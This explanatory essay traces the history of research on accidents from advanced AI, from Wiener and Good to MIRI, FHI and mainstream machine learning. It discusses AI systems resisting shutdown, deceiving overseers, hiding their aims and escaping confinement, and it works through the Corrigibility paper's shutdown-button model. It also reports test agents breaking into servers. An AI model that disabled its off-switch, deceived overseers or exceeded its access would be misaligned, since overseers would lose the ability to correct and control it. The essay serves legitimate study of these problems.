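# How research on accidents from advanced AI began among existential risk researchers and reached mainstream AI

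## What is claimed, and who the two communities are

Research on accidents from advanced AI studies how such AI might cause great harm that neither its designers nor its users wanted, and how to prevent that. "Advanced" AI means AI with broad abilities near or beyond the human level. Nobody had built such a system when people began to write about the danger, and many of the early writers were philosophers and mathematicians whose main worry was human extinction. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, came to many of the same problems later, followed by companies and governments.

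A common summary is that people concerned with existential risk have done most of the work on accidents from advanced AI, and that mainstream interest is recent. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "accident", "existential risk", "mainstream" and "most" mean.

### Accidents, misuse and structural harm

Machine learning researchers have had a standard definition of an accident since 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues) described it as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result when people design an AI system poorly. Poor design includes giving the system the wrong objective, taking too little care over how it learns, and making other mistakes in building it. The paper's running example is a robot that cleans an office. If its designer rewards it for seeing no mess, the robot might disable its own vision, which would earn the full reward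 but isn't what anyone wanted.

The word "accident" was already in use elsewhere. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price reported a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who in pessimistic moments thought that cancer and heart disease were each less likely to kill him than an accident with AI.

Misuse is harm that someone intentionally causes with an AI system. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) give the example of a phishing scam that uses deepfakes, which are realistic but synthetic video or audio. Their typical example of an accident is a self-driving car that crashes because it misreads its surroundings. They argue that many harms are neither, and their main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track a country's missile submarines, that country might fear losing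 its weapons in a first strike and so have a reason to escalate early in a crisis. War would become more likely even though every system worked as intended and nobody misused one. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this structural risk, meaning harm that arises from the way a technology changes people's incentives and circumstances. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) is devoted to this category.

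The categories overlap, because an accident can have a structural cause. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make their car look bad beside competitors' cars. Better engineering alone would not have removed that competitive pressure.

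Accidents differ from misuse in what the people involved intended. If an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself over many steps) broke into a company's computers during a test without being told to, that would be an accident, even if it looked like a crime.

### Existential risk

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that it would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Humanity could therefore survive an existential disaster in a permanently reduced state. A world war fought with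 conventional weapons would not qualify, since humanity could eventually recover.

"Accident" describes how a harm comes about, and "existential" describes how large it is. Most accidents are far too small to be existential, and some existential risks, such as an engineered plague, are cases of misuse. In AI, existential risk researchers have mainly studied accidents that would be large enough to be existential. A superintelligence is an intellect far more capable than the best humans in practically every field, and Bostrom's 2002 paper gives an example of a badly programmed one. Someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The robot that disables its vision fails in much the same way, by satisfying an objective that leaves out what its designers cared about, and differs mainly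 in having much less power.

AI was only one of many risks on Bostrom's list. He ranked the sudden routes to extinction roughly by probability and put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in.

### Who the existential risk researchers were

Existential risk researchers are people who give existential risk as their reason for studying AI, whatever their training. In the 2000s they had two main bases. The first was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set up in July 2000. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology of the field, its first stated mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, and it turned only later to reducing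 the risk from unfriendly ones. The second was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom founded in 2005. He had been in Yale's philosophy department when his 2002 paper appeared. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed at Cambridge in 2012. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists its founders as Price, Tallinn and the astrophysicist Martin Rees.

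Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel paid for much of the early work. Later money came largely from donors connected with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per unit of resources.

These researchers wrote books, institute reports and essays, and a great deal online. LessWrong, a discussion site, grew out of Yudkowsky's posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, and the more technical AI Alignment Forum came later. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes an intellectual ecosystem that they built for themselves, free of academia's baggage but perhaps also without some of its strengths. This slightly overstates their separation from academia, since the group had institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, and it would be more accurate to say that they worked outside AI departments.

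### Who the mainstream is

The mainstream AI community consists of the researchers who publish at the main AI and machine learning venues, together with their universities, companies and professional societies. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) provides one possible list of venues, the conferences it covers in its study of publications from 2020 to 2025. Four are general (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), and others, such as ACL and EMNLP, deal with language.

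The mainstream in this sense also includes most of AI ethics, which studies fairness, accountability and the present social harms of AI, and has its own conferences. AI safety, the research on preventing harm from AI systems, still had no conferences of its own in 2021, when *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* noted that it had become a regular subject of workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI. The existential risk researchers started from possible disasters, whereas computer science, according to Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), had no culture of assessing the possible harms of new technologies in its publications.

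People in mainstream AI sometimes distinguished sharply between the two communities. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* (2018) reproduces a press report in which Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, said that the people worried about superintelligence were philosophers, social scientists and writers, not the researchers working on AI.

That was never quite true. Stuart Russell is a pioneer of AI who was also connected with the Cambridge centre on existential risk, and in August 2016 he and colleagues opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. *Concrete Problems*, by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, is harder still to place. It described the Oxford institute and MIRI as a separate "futurist community" whose work had paid little attention to modern machine learning. Yet in 2021 Amodei co-founded the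 company Anthropic and Christiano started the Alignment Research Center, and *Timeline of AI safety* lists both as AI safety organisations. Anyone who sorts papers or people into two groups has to decide where such cases go, and the decision can change the result.

### Four questions

The common summary bundles together four questions that can have different answers:

1. Who first described the problems?
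2. Why did mainstream AI researchers take them up?
3. How much work does the mainstream now do on them?
4. Does the field's origin still shape the work?

Even if the mathematician Norbert Wiener described the central problem in 1960, forty years before the Singularity Institute existed, hardly anyone may have worked on it until Yudkowsky and Bostrom did. Mainstream researchers could then have taken it up for their own reasons, such as products that behaved in unintended ways. A field can also grow to many times the size of its founding group and still keep the founders' vocabulary or funders.

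Whether "most work" is accurate also depends on the period, since it can be true of 2010 and false of 2026. People tend to repeat the summary without a date, which makes it hard to test or refute.

The results of a literature review depend as much on which sources it counts as on the dates it covers. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mainly peer-reviewed papers from two large databases, searched up to November 2023. They acknowledge that this leaves out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where some communities hold their main discussions. Counting only posts on those two forums would skew the results just as much in the other direction.

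Researchers also disagree about what the field is. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, point out that researchers often define AI safety as preventing harm from AI systems in general, but in practice tend to reserve the name for catastrophic risks from future systems. They argue for the general definition, under which work on bias, privacy and misinformation belongs to AI safety too. The choice affects how the field's history is told, because if the field covers only catastrophic risks, existential risk researchers are its founders almost by definition, whereas if it covers harm in general, they are one group among several.

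The word "interest" also needs care, because mainstream researchers could evidently take up a problem without sharing the reason others had raised it. In 2020, four years after *Concrete Problems*, Critch and Krueger knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length.

### The main positions

Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace AI safety from the conjectures of Alan Turing and the mathematician I. J. Good to more rigorous work by Yudkowsky and Bostrom in the 2000s. Roytburg and Miller likewise write that AI safety originates with philosophers such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh disagree, and treat AI safety as a natural extension of the engineering that makes aircraft, medicines and computer networks safe.

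Accounts differ on why mainstream AI researchers took up the subject. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir by a researcher who began a doctorate while the field was establishing itself, credits large language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) with convincing AI researchers that the problems were real. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, point instead to deliberate community-building through forums, career advice and prize competitions, and to a large infusion of money in 2022.

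Few people now deny that mainstream work has grown, and the disagreement over its extent is mostly about what to count.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that ideas from effective altruism and existential risk research are still foundational to the field and influence how technology companies and policymakers think about AI. *Whose Safety?* (2026) goes much further. Following Gebru and Torres (2024), it connects the field's roots to the eugenics tradition and argues that most AI developers' safety frameworks leave out discrimination because of a preoccupation with catastrophe.

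### Dates

Most of these dates come from *Timeline of AI safety*; the date of the Puerto Rico conference comes from *Activism by the AI Community* (2020).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1951 | Alan Turing suggests in a lecture that thinking machines might one day take control |
| 1960 | Norbert Wiener publishes "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" |
| 1965 | I. J. Good describes an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines |
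| July 2000 | Yudkowsky and two co-founders set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence |
| 2002 | Bostrom publishes *Existential Risks* |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford |
| 2008 | Steve Omohundro publishes "The Basic AI Drives" |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes the book *Superintelligence* |
| January 2015 | A conference in Puerto Rico discusses safe and beneficial AI |
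| 2016 | Amodei and colleagues publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
| Late 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2023 | AI researchers and company heads sign a statement on extinction risk; Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit |
| July 2026 | AI agents under test at OpenAI break into servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |

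## The case that existential risk researchers began the field

The case that existential risk researchers founded the field rests on their sustained work on the danger, which others had noticed before them. In *History of AI Risk Thought*, the forum user pedrochaves traces the idea to Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might replace humans as the dominant agents on Earth. Earlier writers gave the danger a paragraph or an essay and then returned to other subjects. From 2000, a small group worked on it for years while most AI scientists ignored it. They split it into arguments precise enough for others to criticize and put at least one piece of it into mathematics.

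### What Turing, Good and Vinge left undone

Alan Turing raised the subject twice in 1951. In the better-known remark, from a lecture, he expected machines to take control at some stage and mentioned Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*. According to *Irony with a Point*, a study of his writing on intelligent machines, that passage was mainly about intellectuals who would fear for their jobs, so the remark is hard to treat as a plain forecast. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes the other remark, in which Turing imagined keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" but thought humans would still feel greatly humbled. He did not go on to ask whether a machine might have a reason to stop people from turning it off.

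I. J. Good, a colleague of Turing's, went further in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He added that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", which is very nearly what people now mean by alignment. pedrochaves dates the first explicit warning to Good's writing in 1970, but this one came eleven years earlier. Good (1962) again assumed machines that were "properly 'motivated'" and worried about the overpopulation and unemployment they would bring.

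His best-known paper, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, contains the argument that later writers quote most:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

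The argument assumes that each improvement makes the next one achievable, and Good did not estimate how quickly further improvements might become harder. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Meeting that condition is the safety problem, and Good did not pursue it further. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, but most of it is a theory of how brains and machines might represent meaning.

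The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) as a talk for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He said that Good had described runaway machine intelligence without pursuing "its most disturbing consequences". Vinge thought that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030 and that human extinction was one possible result. He also explained why he expected two obvious precautions to fail.

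One precaution is to lock the machine up and let it only give advice. Vinge asked his audience to imagine being shut in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. He thought that the prisoners, given some years of their own time, could surely come up with helpful advice that would also happen to set them free. The other precaution is to build rules into the machine. Vinge believed that rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less capable, and that competition would then favour people who built machines with looser rules.

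In the house analogy, Vinge assumed that the machine, like a human prisoner, would want to get out. He gave no reason why it would, and he did not propose research into designing a machine that wouldn't. He thought competition made the outcome inevitable, and he spent much of the rest of the talk on ways to make humans more intelligent using computers.

Martin Rees was unimpressed by this literature. Burden et al. report that in his book *Our Final Century* he placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond)" of the visionary fringe. He also compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. Some years later he co-founded the Cambridge centre that studies existential risks.

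### Yudkowsky and Friendly AI

Vinge's ideas circulated on the Extropians, a mailing list for futurists, and pedrochaves credits those discussions with producing the next generation of writers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky, who was self-taught, started the Singularity Institute with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original aim was to bring about advanced AI sooner.

*Creating Friendly AI* (2001), his first long treatment of safety, already takes the danger seriously. Its central argument has roughly this form:

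1. An AI that can rewrite itself might become superintelligent very quickly.
2. The first AI to do so would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world".
3. What happens next would then depend on what that AI was trying to do, so its designers have to get its goals right beforehand.

The view that a single design decision would settle everything assumes that self-improvement is fast, that one system gets far ahead of all the others, and that great intelligence brings great physical power. Anyone who rejects one of these assumptions loses the reason for believing this, but can still worry about AI.

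Yudkowsky's proposed solution was an AI whose main goal is to become friendlier. It would treat its current idea of friendliness as provisional and revise it from experience using Bayesian methods, which update a probability as evidence comes in. Burden et al. note that he later called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete, including this book.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) addresses whose values an AI should have, a question that would remain even if engineers could give it any goal they liked. Yudkowsky argued that it should carry out what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we want to be. The AI would act only where those idealised wishes agree. He offered this as a philosophy of design and gave no method for computing it. As Burden et al. point out, he also left open how much agreement would be enough.

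In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote a chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic collection that Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited. He distinguished two kinds of mistake. In a technical failure, the system doesn't work as its designers expect because they misunderstand it. In a philosophical failure, the system works as designed, but it was designed to do the wrong thing. Norbert Wiener had given a similar warning in 1960. Both kinds of failure are accidents, and both are possible in systems much weaker than the ones Yudkowsky had in mind.

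### Bostrom, Omohundro and the standard argument

In a 2003 paper, Bostrom described his most famous example, a superintelligent system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The system works out that it could make more by turning the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. It also has a reason to stop its overseers from interfering, since that would mean fewer paperclips.

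Asking for less does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the goal is to make exactly one million paperclips and then shut down safely. The system can never be quite certain that it has made a million, because it might have miscounted or suffered a hardware fault. Counting again always raises the probability of success slightly, so a system that maximises that probability has a reason to turn the planet into a machine for counting paperclips. Bostrom calls such results perverse instantiation, meaning that the system achieves what its makers literally asked for in a way they would hate.

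The fix fails because the system maximises a probability and gives no weight to anything else. A system that stopped once it was 99.9 per cent sure would not behave this way. The example therefore shows how dangerous one kind of decision rule could be, and it matters a lot whether anyone will build a system that uses that rule.

Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) supplied the reason missing from Vinge's house analogy. Whatever its goal, an AI is less likely to achieve it if someone switches the AI off, replaces its goal or takes away its resources. A system that plans ahead would take this into account, so it would tend to protect itself and its goal, acquire resources and improve its own abilities, even if nobody had programmed it to care about these things. Omohundro called these tendencies drives and wrote that they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted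 them.

Bostrom generalised the point in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), arguing that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, which he called instrumental convergence. He also set out the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. He was answering people who expect a very intelligent machine to realise that turning people into paperclips is wrong. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. The thesis is hard to deny under that definition, because skill at choosing means doesn't determine which ends to pursue. But it is a claim about which goals are possible, and doesn't by itself show which goals real systems are likely to have.

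Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas together. Burden et al. compress the case up to that point into three steps:

1. Progress in AI will be sudden and will produce a generally capable, goal-directed superintelligence that can dominate the rest of the world.
2. Because of instrumental convergence, almost any goal such a system might have would lead to an existential catastrophe.
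3. So building one will lead to catastrophe unless its designers are very careful.

The book drew praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk and reached readers far outside the field. In a review for the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) judged it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature on the subject. This supports the case that existential risk researchers began the field, because a literature already existed by then and the best work in it came from the Oxford institute.

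### Garfinkel's objection and other doubts

Some of the most careful criticism came from people close to these researchers. Ben Garfinkel, who worked at Bostrom's institute, objected to the second step of the argument. He said that even if most possible goals would lead an AI to seek power, the goals people actually give it might not, because people don't choose designs at random.

He compared it to the windows of an aeroplane. A plane with 100 windows, each either open or shut, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, and all but one of them leave at least one window open. Airliners still fly with their windows shut, because engineers look for the one arrangement that works, and customers and regulators give them good reason to find it. Instrumental convergence can predict something about real systems only if there is some reason to think that designers will fail to find the safe goals.

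Garfinkel added that safety and capability are less separate than the argument implies. A system is useful partly because it understands what its operator means, so it would be odd if engineers learned to build a highly capable system that couldn't understand its instructions.

Burden et al. accept much of this. They write that if progress is gradual, engineers will probably see moderately capable systems misbehave and correct the next ones. But they argue that engineers may not get the chance, because progress might not be gradual. Even if it is in general, the ability to deceive might improve suddenly, so that a system hides its aims until it is powerful. They also think that alignment research is proving harder than making systems more capable, and that a slight misalignment in a powerful enough system would be fatal.

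The reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument. The original argument based its conclusion on a fact about nearly all goals. The reply relies instead on engineering predictions about how fast systems improve, how well they can hide their aims, and how hard alignment is. Plane makers can test whether a window is open, but it is much less clear that AI developers can test whether a system is concealing something, and the disagreement seems to depend mainly on this. Burden et al. also cite Joe Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070. He has since raised it to more than 10 per cent, but even that is well below what would make catastrophe the default outcome.

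Other critics disputed the first step. Paul Christiano argued that people usually build slightly worse versions of a technology first, particularly when many people are trying to build it. AI Impacts, a forecasting project that the Singularity Institute's successor helped fund, searched history for sudden technological jumps and found few. Defenders responded by describing disasters that don't need a jump. In one of Christiano's scenarios, humans gradually lose control as institutions hand more and more work to systems that pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as fewer reported crimes in place of fewer crimes.

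The engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether a superintelligence would be a single agent. He described a future of many AI services, each performing a limited task with limited resources, which together could do everything a general agent could. Burden et al. agree that this world would be safer, but they expect companies to build general agents anyway because they would be more profitable. They expect companies to favour goal-directed systems for the same reason, even though humans are generally intelligent without consistently maximising anything.

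These exchanges matter to the question of who founded the field. Unlike Good and Vinge, the existential risk researchers had, by the late 2010s, a stated argument, a list of its premises, and critics, many from their own circle, who were examining those premises one by one.

### The shutdown problem

The existential risk researchers also produced technical work, and *Corrigibility* is the clearest example. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky wrote it at MIRI, the renamed Singularity Institute, with Stuart Armstrong of the Oxford institute. They presented it at an AAAI conference workshop in January 2015.

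Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, start from Omohundro's point that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. They call an agent corrigible if it meets at least four conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
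4. It keeps itself correctable when it changes its own code, and makes new agents only if they are correctable too.

To study this, they use a very small model in which the agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. One scoring rule, or utility function, measures how well the agent does its task, and another rewards it for shutting down. The agent uses the task rule if the programmers don't press the button and the shutdown rule if they do. It always picks the action with the highest expected score, the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities.

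How the agent treats the button then depends on how many points it gets for a shutdown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent gets 10 points for completing the task, loses 0.5 points if it disables the button, and loses none if it presses the button itself. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers will press the button.

| Value of shutdown | Expected score if the agent does nothing | Expected score of the alternative | Result |
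|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 | Disable the button: 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 | The agent disables the button |
| 20 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 | Press the button itself: 20 | The agent presses the button |
| 10 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 10 | Pay 0.1 to keep the button working: 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 | The agent lets the button break |

All three rows agree with results that Soares and colleagues prove. Their first theorem shows that there is always a value of shutdown below which the agent will give up some utility to prevent a button press, and it includes a formula for one such value. With the numbers above, the formula gives 5. The second theorem covers the opposite mistake, in which shutdown is worth too much. In that case, an agent that can't reach its own button is more alarming than one that can, since it might deliberately do harm to get its programmers to press it.

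When shutdown is worth between 5 and 10, the agent in this example neither disables the button nor presses it. This is less of a solution than it looks, because the safe range depends on how much value the agent loses by interfering. If the agent lost only 0.1 by disabling the button, it would do so whenever shutdown was worth less than 9. The smaller this loss, the closer the value of shutdown has to be to exactly 10, and very capable agents would presumably lose little.

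The natural response is to make the agent indifferent to whether someone presses the button. Armstrong had proposed a way to do this, and Soares and colleagues study a variant that adds to the agent's score after each press. The addition is just large enough to make the expected score after a press equal to the expected score without one. The agent then gains nothing by preventing a press, and it shuts down when told to.

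The agent also has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machinery obey the button would lower its score by 0.1. Suppose too that the shutdown rule gives 0 for a clean shutdown and −1,000 if the machinery keeps running. If the agent makes the machinery obey, it expects 9.9 without a press, and compensation of 9.9 brings its score after a press to 9.9 as well. If it doesn't, it expects 10 without a press, and after a press compensation of 1,010 cancels the penalty and brings its score to 10. The agent therefore doesn't make the machinery obey. Soares and colleagues prove that this is true however little the agent gains and however terrible the failed shutdown would be.

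They use a coin toss to illustrate a stranger consequence of indifference. The agent scores 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching is worth 5 on average. But the agent can also build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, which is worth 10, and compensation makes a press worth 10 too. The agent therefore builds the arm, because doing so raises its expected score from 5 to 10. In a larger setting, the same reasoning could lead an agent to gamble wildly and arrange its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

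In their history, Burden et al. treat the paper as showing that every value for shutdown has bad consequences. Soares and colleagues are more cautious, saying it "seems possible" that no simple combination of the two scoring rules will work. They suggest that a different kind of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the problem with the coin. They consider the agent's neglect of its own shutdown mechanism harder to fix, because it comes from the compensation itself.

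They also reject two easier remedies. If the programmers added penalties for deception, the agent would look for ways of misleading people that the penalties didn't cover. Making the agent uncertain about its goal, an idea that researchers at Berkeley later developed in the off-switch game, would let it learn more about what people want, but it would still resist correction if the programmers had made a mistake about how it should learn. In their example, an agent that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

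The results need no advanced mathematics. According to *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online introduction to the paper, they follow quite directly from the assumption that the agent maximises expected utility. Anyone can therefore check them, but they apply only to agents of that kind. The second row of the table is also open to dispute. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes deliberately giving an AI the goal of shutting down. Such an AI would press its own off-button if it could reach it, and if it escaped human control it would shut down and harm nobody. Goldstein thinks the AI's reasons to manipulate people are a less serious problem than Soares and colleagues suggest.

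"Corrigibility" (2015) is good evidence that existential risk researchers began the field, because ordinary engineering gave nobody a reason to write it. As Soares and colleagues say, making a simple program stop at the press of a button is straightforward. The difficulty appears only when a system can think of disabling the button or persuading people not to press it. No system in 2015 could do that, so only someone worried about much more capable machines would have found the problem.

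Yet they took their real example of a machine finding a solution nobody intended from ordinary computer science. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002 that they had used a program imitating evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting designs worked as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers.

### The four institutes

Before 2015 nearly all research on accidents from advanced AI came from a few small organisations. MIRI was the most technical of them and the furthest from academic life. In 2011 its offices were four apartments in Berkeley. It started the Singularity Summit, a series of public conferences, in 2006 with Stanford University and funding from Peter Thiel. It sold the conference, along with MIRI's former name, in December 2012. MIRI's larger grants came years later. The foundation Open Philanthropy recommended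 about $2.1 million over two years in 2019 and a further $7.7 million over two years in 2020, and in 2021 the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin gave several million dollars' worth of Ethereum.

In January 2024 MIRI, which was founded to speed up AI, announced that it was putting policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and it called for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more capable than humans. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025.

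The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) belonged to Oxford's philosophy faculty and to the university's school for research on long-term problems. Besides Bostrom, its staff included the futurist Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Toby Ord. Between 2008 and 2010 it produced 22 journal articles and 34 book chapters. Much of its work was on other subjects, such as human enhancement and why people have found no evidence of aliens, so counting its whole output as AI research would overstate the size of the early field. Its main funders included the insurer Amlin, Musk, the European Research Council and the Leverhulme Trust, and in 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of up to £13.4 million. The university closed the institute on 16 April 2024. FHI said it had "faced increasing administrative headwinds" within the philosophy faculty.

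The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge always covered more than AI. Its researchers have also worked on biological weapons, biodiversity and climate engineering. In 2016 it launched a separate centre for AI, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which Huw Price led.

The youngest of the four is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which the physicist Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others founded in 2014. It funded and publicised other people's research more than it did its own, helped by $10 million from Musk in 2015. It funded FHI, among others. It is still active, mostly in public campaigning and policy.

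The four institutes shared many of the same people and donors. Tallinn helped found two and funded a third, Armstrong at FHI wrote with MIRI researchers, and Musk and Open Philanthropy each supported more than one. This overlap makes it easier to speak of a single founding group. It also made agreement among the institutes weaker evidence than it might have seemed from outside.

### Three eras, and an origin that critics accept

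Burden et al. divide the history into three eras. In the first, until about 2000, writers such as Turing, Good and Vinge speculated without a formal framework or supporting observations. In the second, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others used decision theory and Bayesian probability to reason about AI systems as rational agents, and gave the subject a shared vocabulary and its own institutes. The third began shortly after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared, when new funding and rapid advances in deep learning made experiments much more common.

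The division fits the texts well. Nothing before 2000 resembles the step-by-step arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom, let alone the theorems in *Corrigibility*. But Burden et al. cover only the history of what they call AI existential safety, so they leave out earlier work on smaller machine accidents, even where the failures were similar. Their chapter also comes from inside the community it describes, and Rees co-edited the book it appears in. The forum history by pedrochaves has the same limitation because it summarises an account by Luke Muehlhauser, who used to run MIRI.

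Critics of the field, including Ahmed and colleagues and the writers who connect it to the eugenics tradition, give much the same account of its origins as its admirers do. Because these critics have no wish to flatter Yudkowsky or Bostrom, their agreement is good evidence that existential risk researchers created the community that now calls its work AI safety. It is weaker evidence about who first studied accidents from advanced AI, because both critics and admirers start with that community and trace its history backwards.

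## The case that accident research has older roots in engineering and AI

Engineers were studying unintended harm from machines long before there were institutes for existential risk, and by the 1980s some of them were studying software. On this view, Yudkowsky and Bostrom joined an existing subject, and the community that traces its history to them has mistaken its own origins for the subject's. The best evidence is a 1960 warning in *Science*, research on software safety, and a technical paper that two computer scientists presented at a leading AI conference six years before the Singularity Institute was founded.

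### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that machines able to learn could be both effective and dangerous. His argument was roughly this:

1. A learning machine adjusts its own strategy, so its designers lose track of how it reaches its decisions.
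2. It also works much faster than they can follow.
3. Stopping a machine in time takes information as well as a switch, because people have to know that something is going wrong.
4. They may therefore find out too late that they should have turned it off.
5. So they need to be sure at the outset that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

His evidence for the first step was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice.

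Wiener's simplest example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner might go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory doesn't need to be intelligent for this to happen, and the harm fits the definition of an accident in *Concrete Problems*.

His other main example is a machine that learns to decide when to launch weapons. Nobody could train it on real wars, because fighting enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, and military technology would change in the meantime. Its designers would have to train it on a war game instead. If the game's rules for winning left out something the country cared about, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

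Wiener also compared the owner of an intelligent machine to a slave owner who wants his slave to be both clever and obedient. He thought nobody could fully have both. Fifty-five years later, Soares and colleagues used utility functions to study much the same tension.

The press covered Wiener's warnings, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper clipping headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil". Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher known for a checkers program that learned from experience, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote, in a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints. He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, everything that comes out of a machine was put in by someone, and that any intentions it seems to have are either its programmer's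 or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them under rules the programmer wrote.

This is a good reply to anyone who imagines a machine with a will of its own, but it does little to answer the bottle factory example, where the trouble comes entirely from the owner's instructions. Samuel also concedes quite a lot by allowing for "subsidiary intentions", because Omohundro's drives are subsidiary intentions in exactly this sense.

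Samuel had not changed his mind two decades later. In comments drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later warnings an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged his fears largely unjustified. He preferred Wiener's 1952 view that the dangers of machines were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", which he thought was still true. Yet a machine that faithfully carries out someone's mistake is a standard case of an AI accident, so the two men seem to have disagreed more about how much harm to expect than about how machines could cause it.

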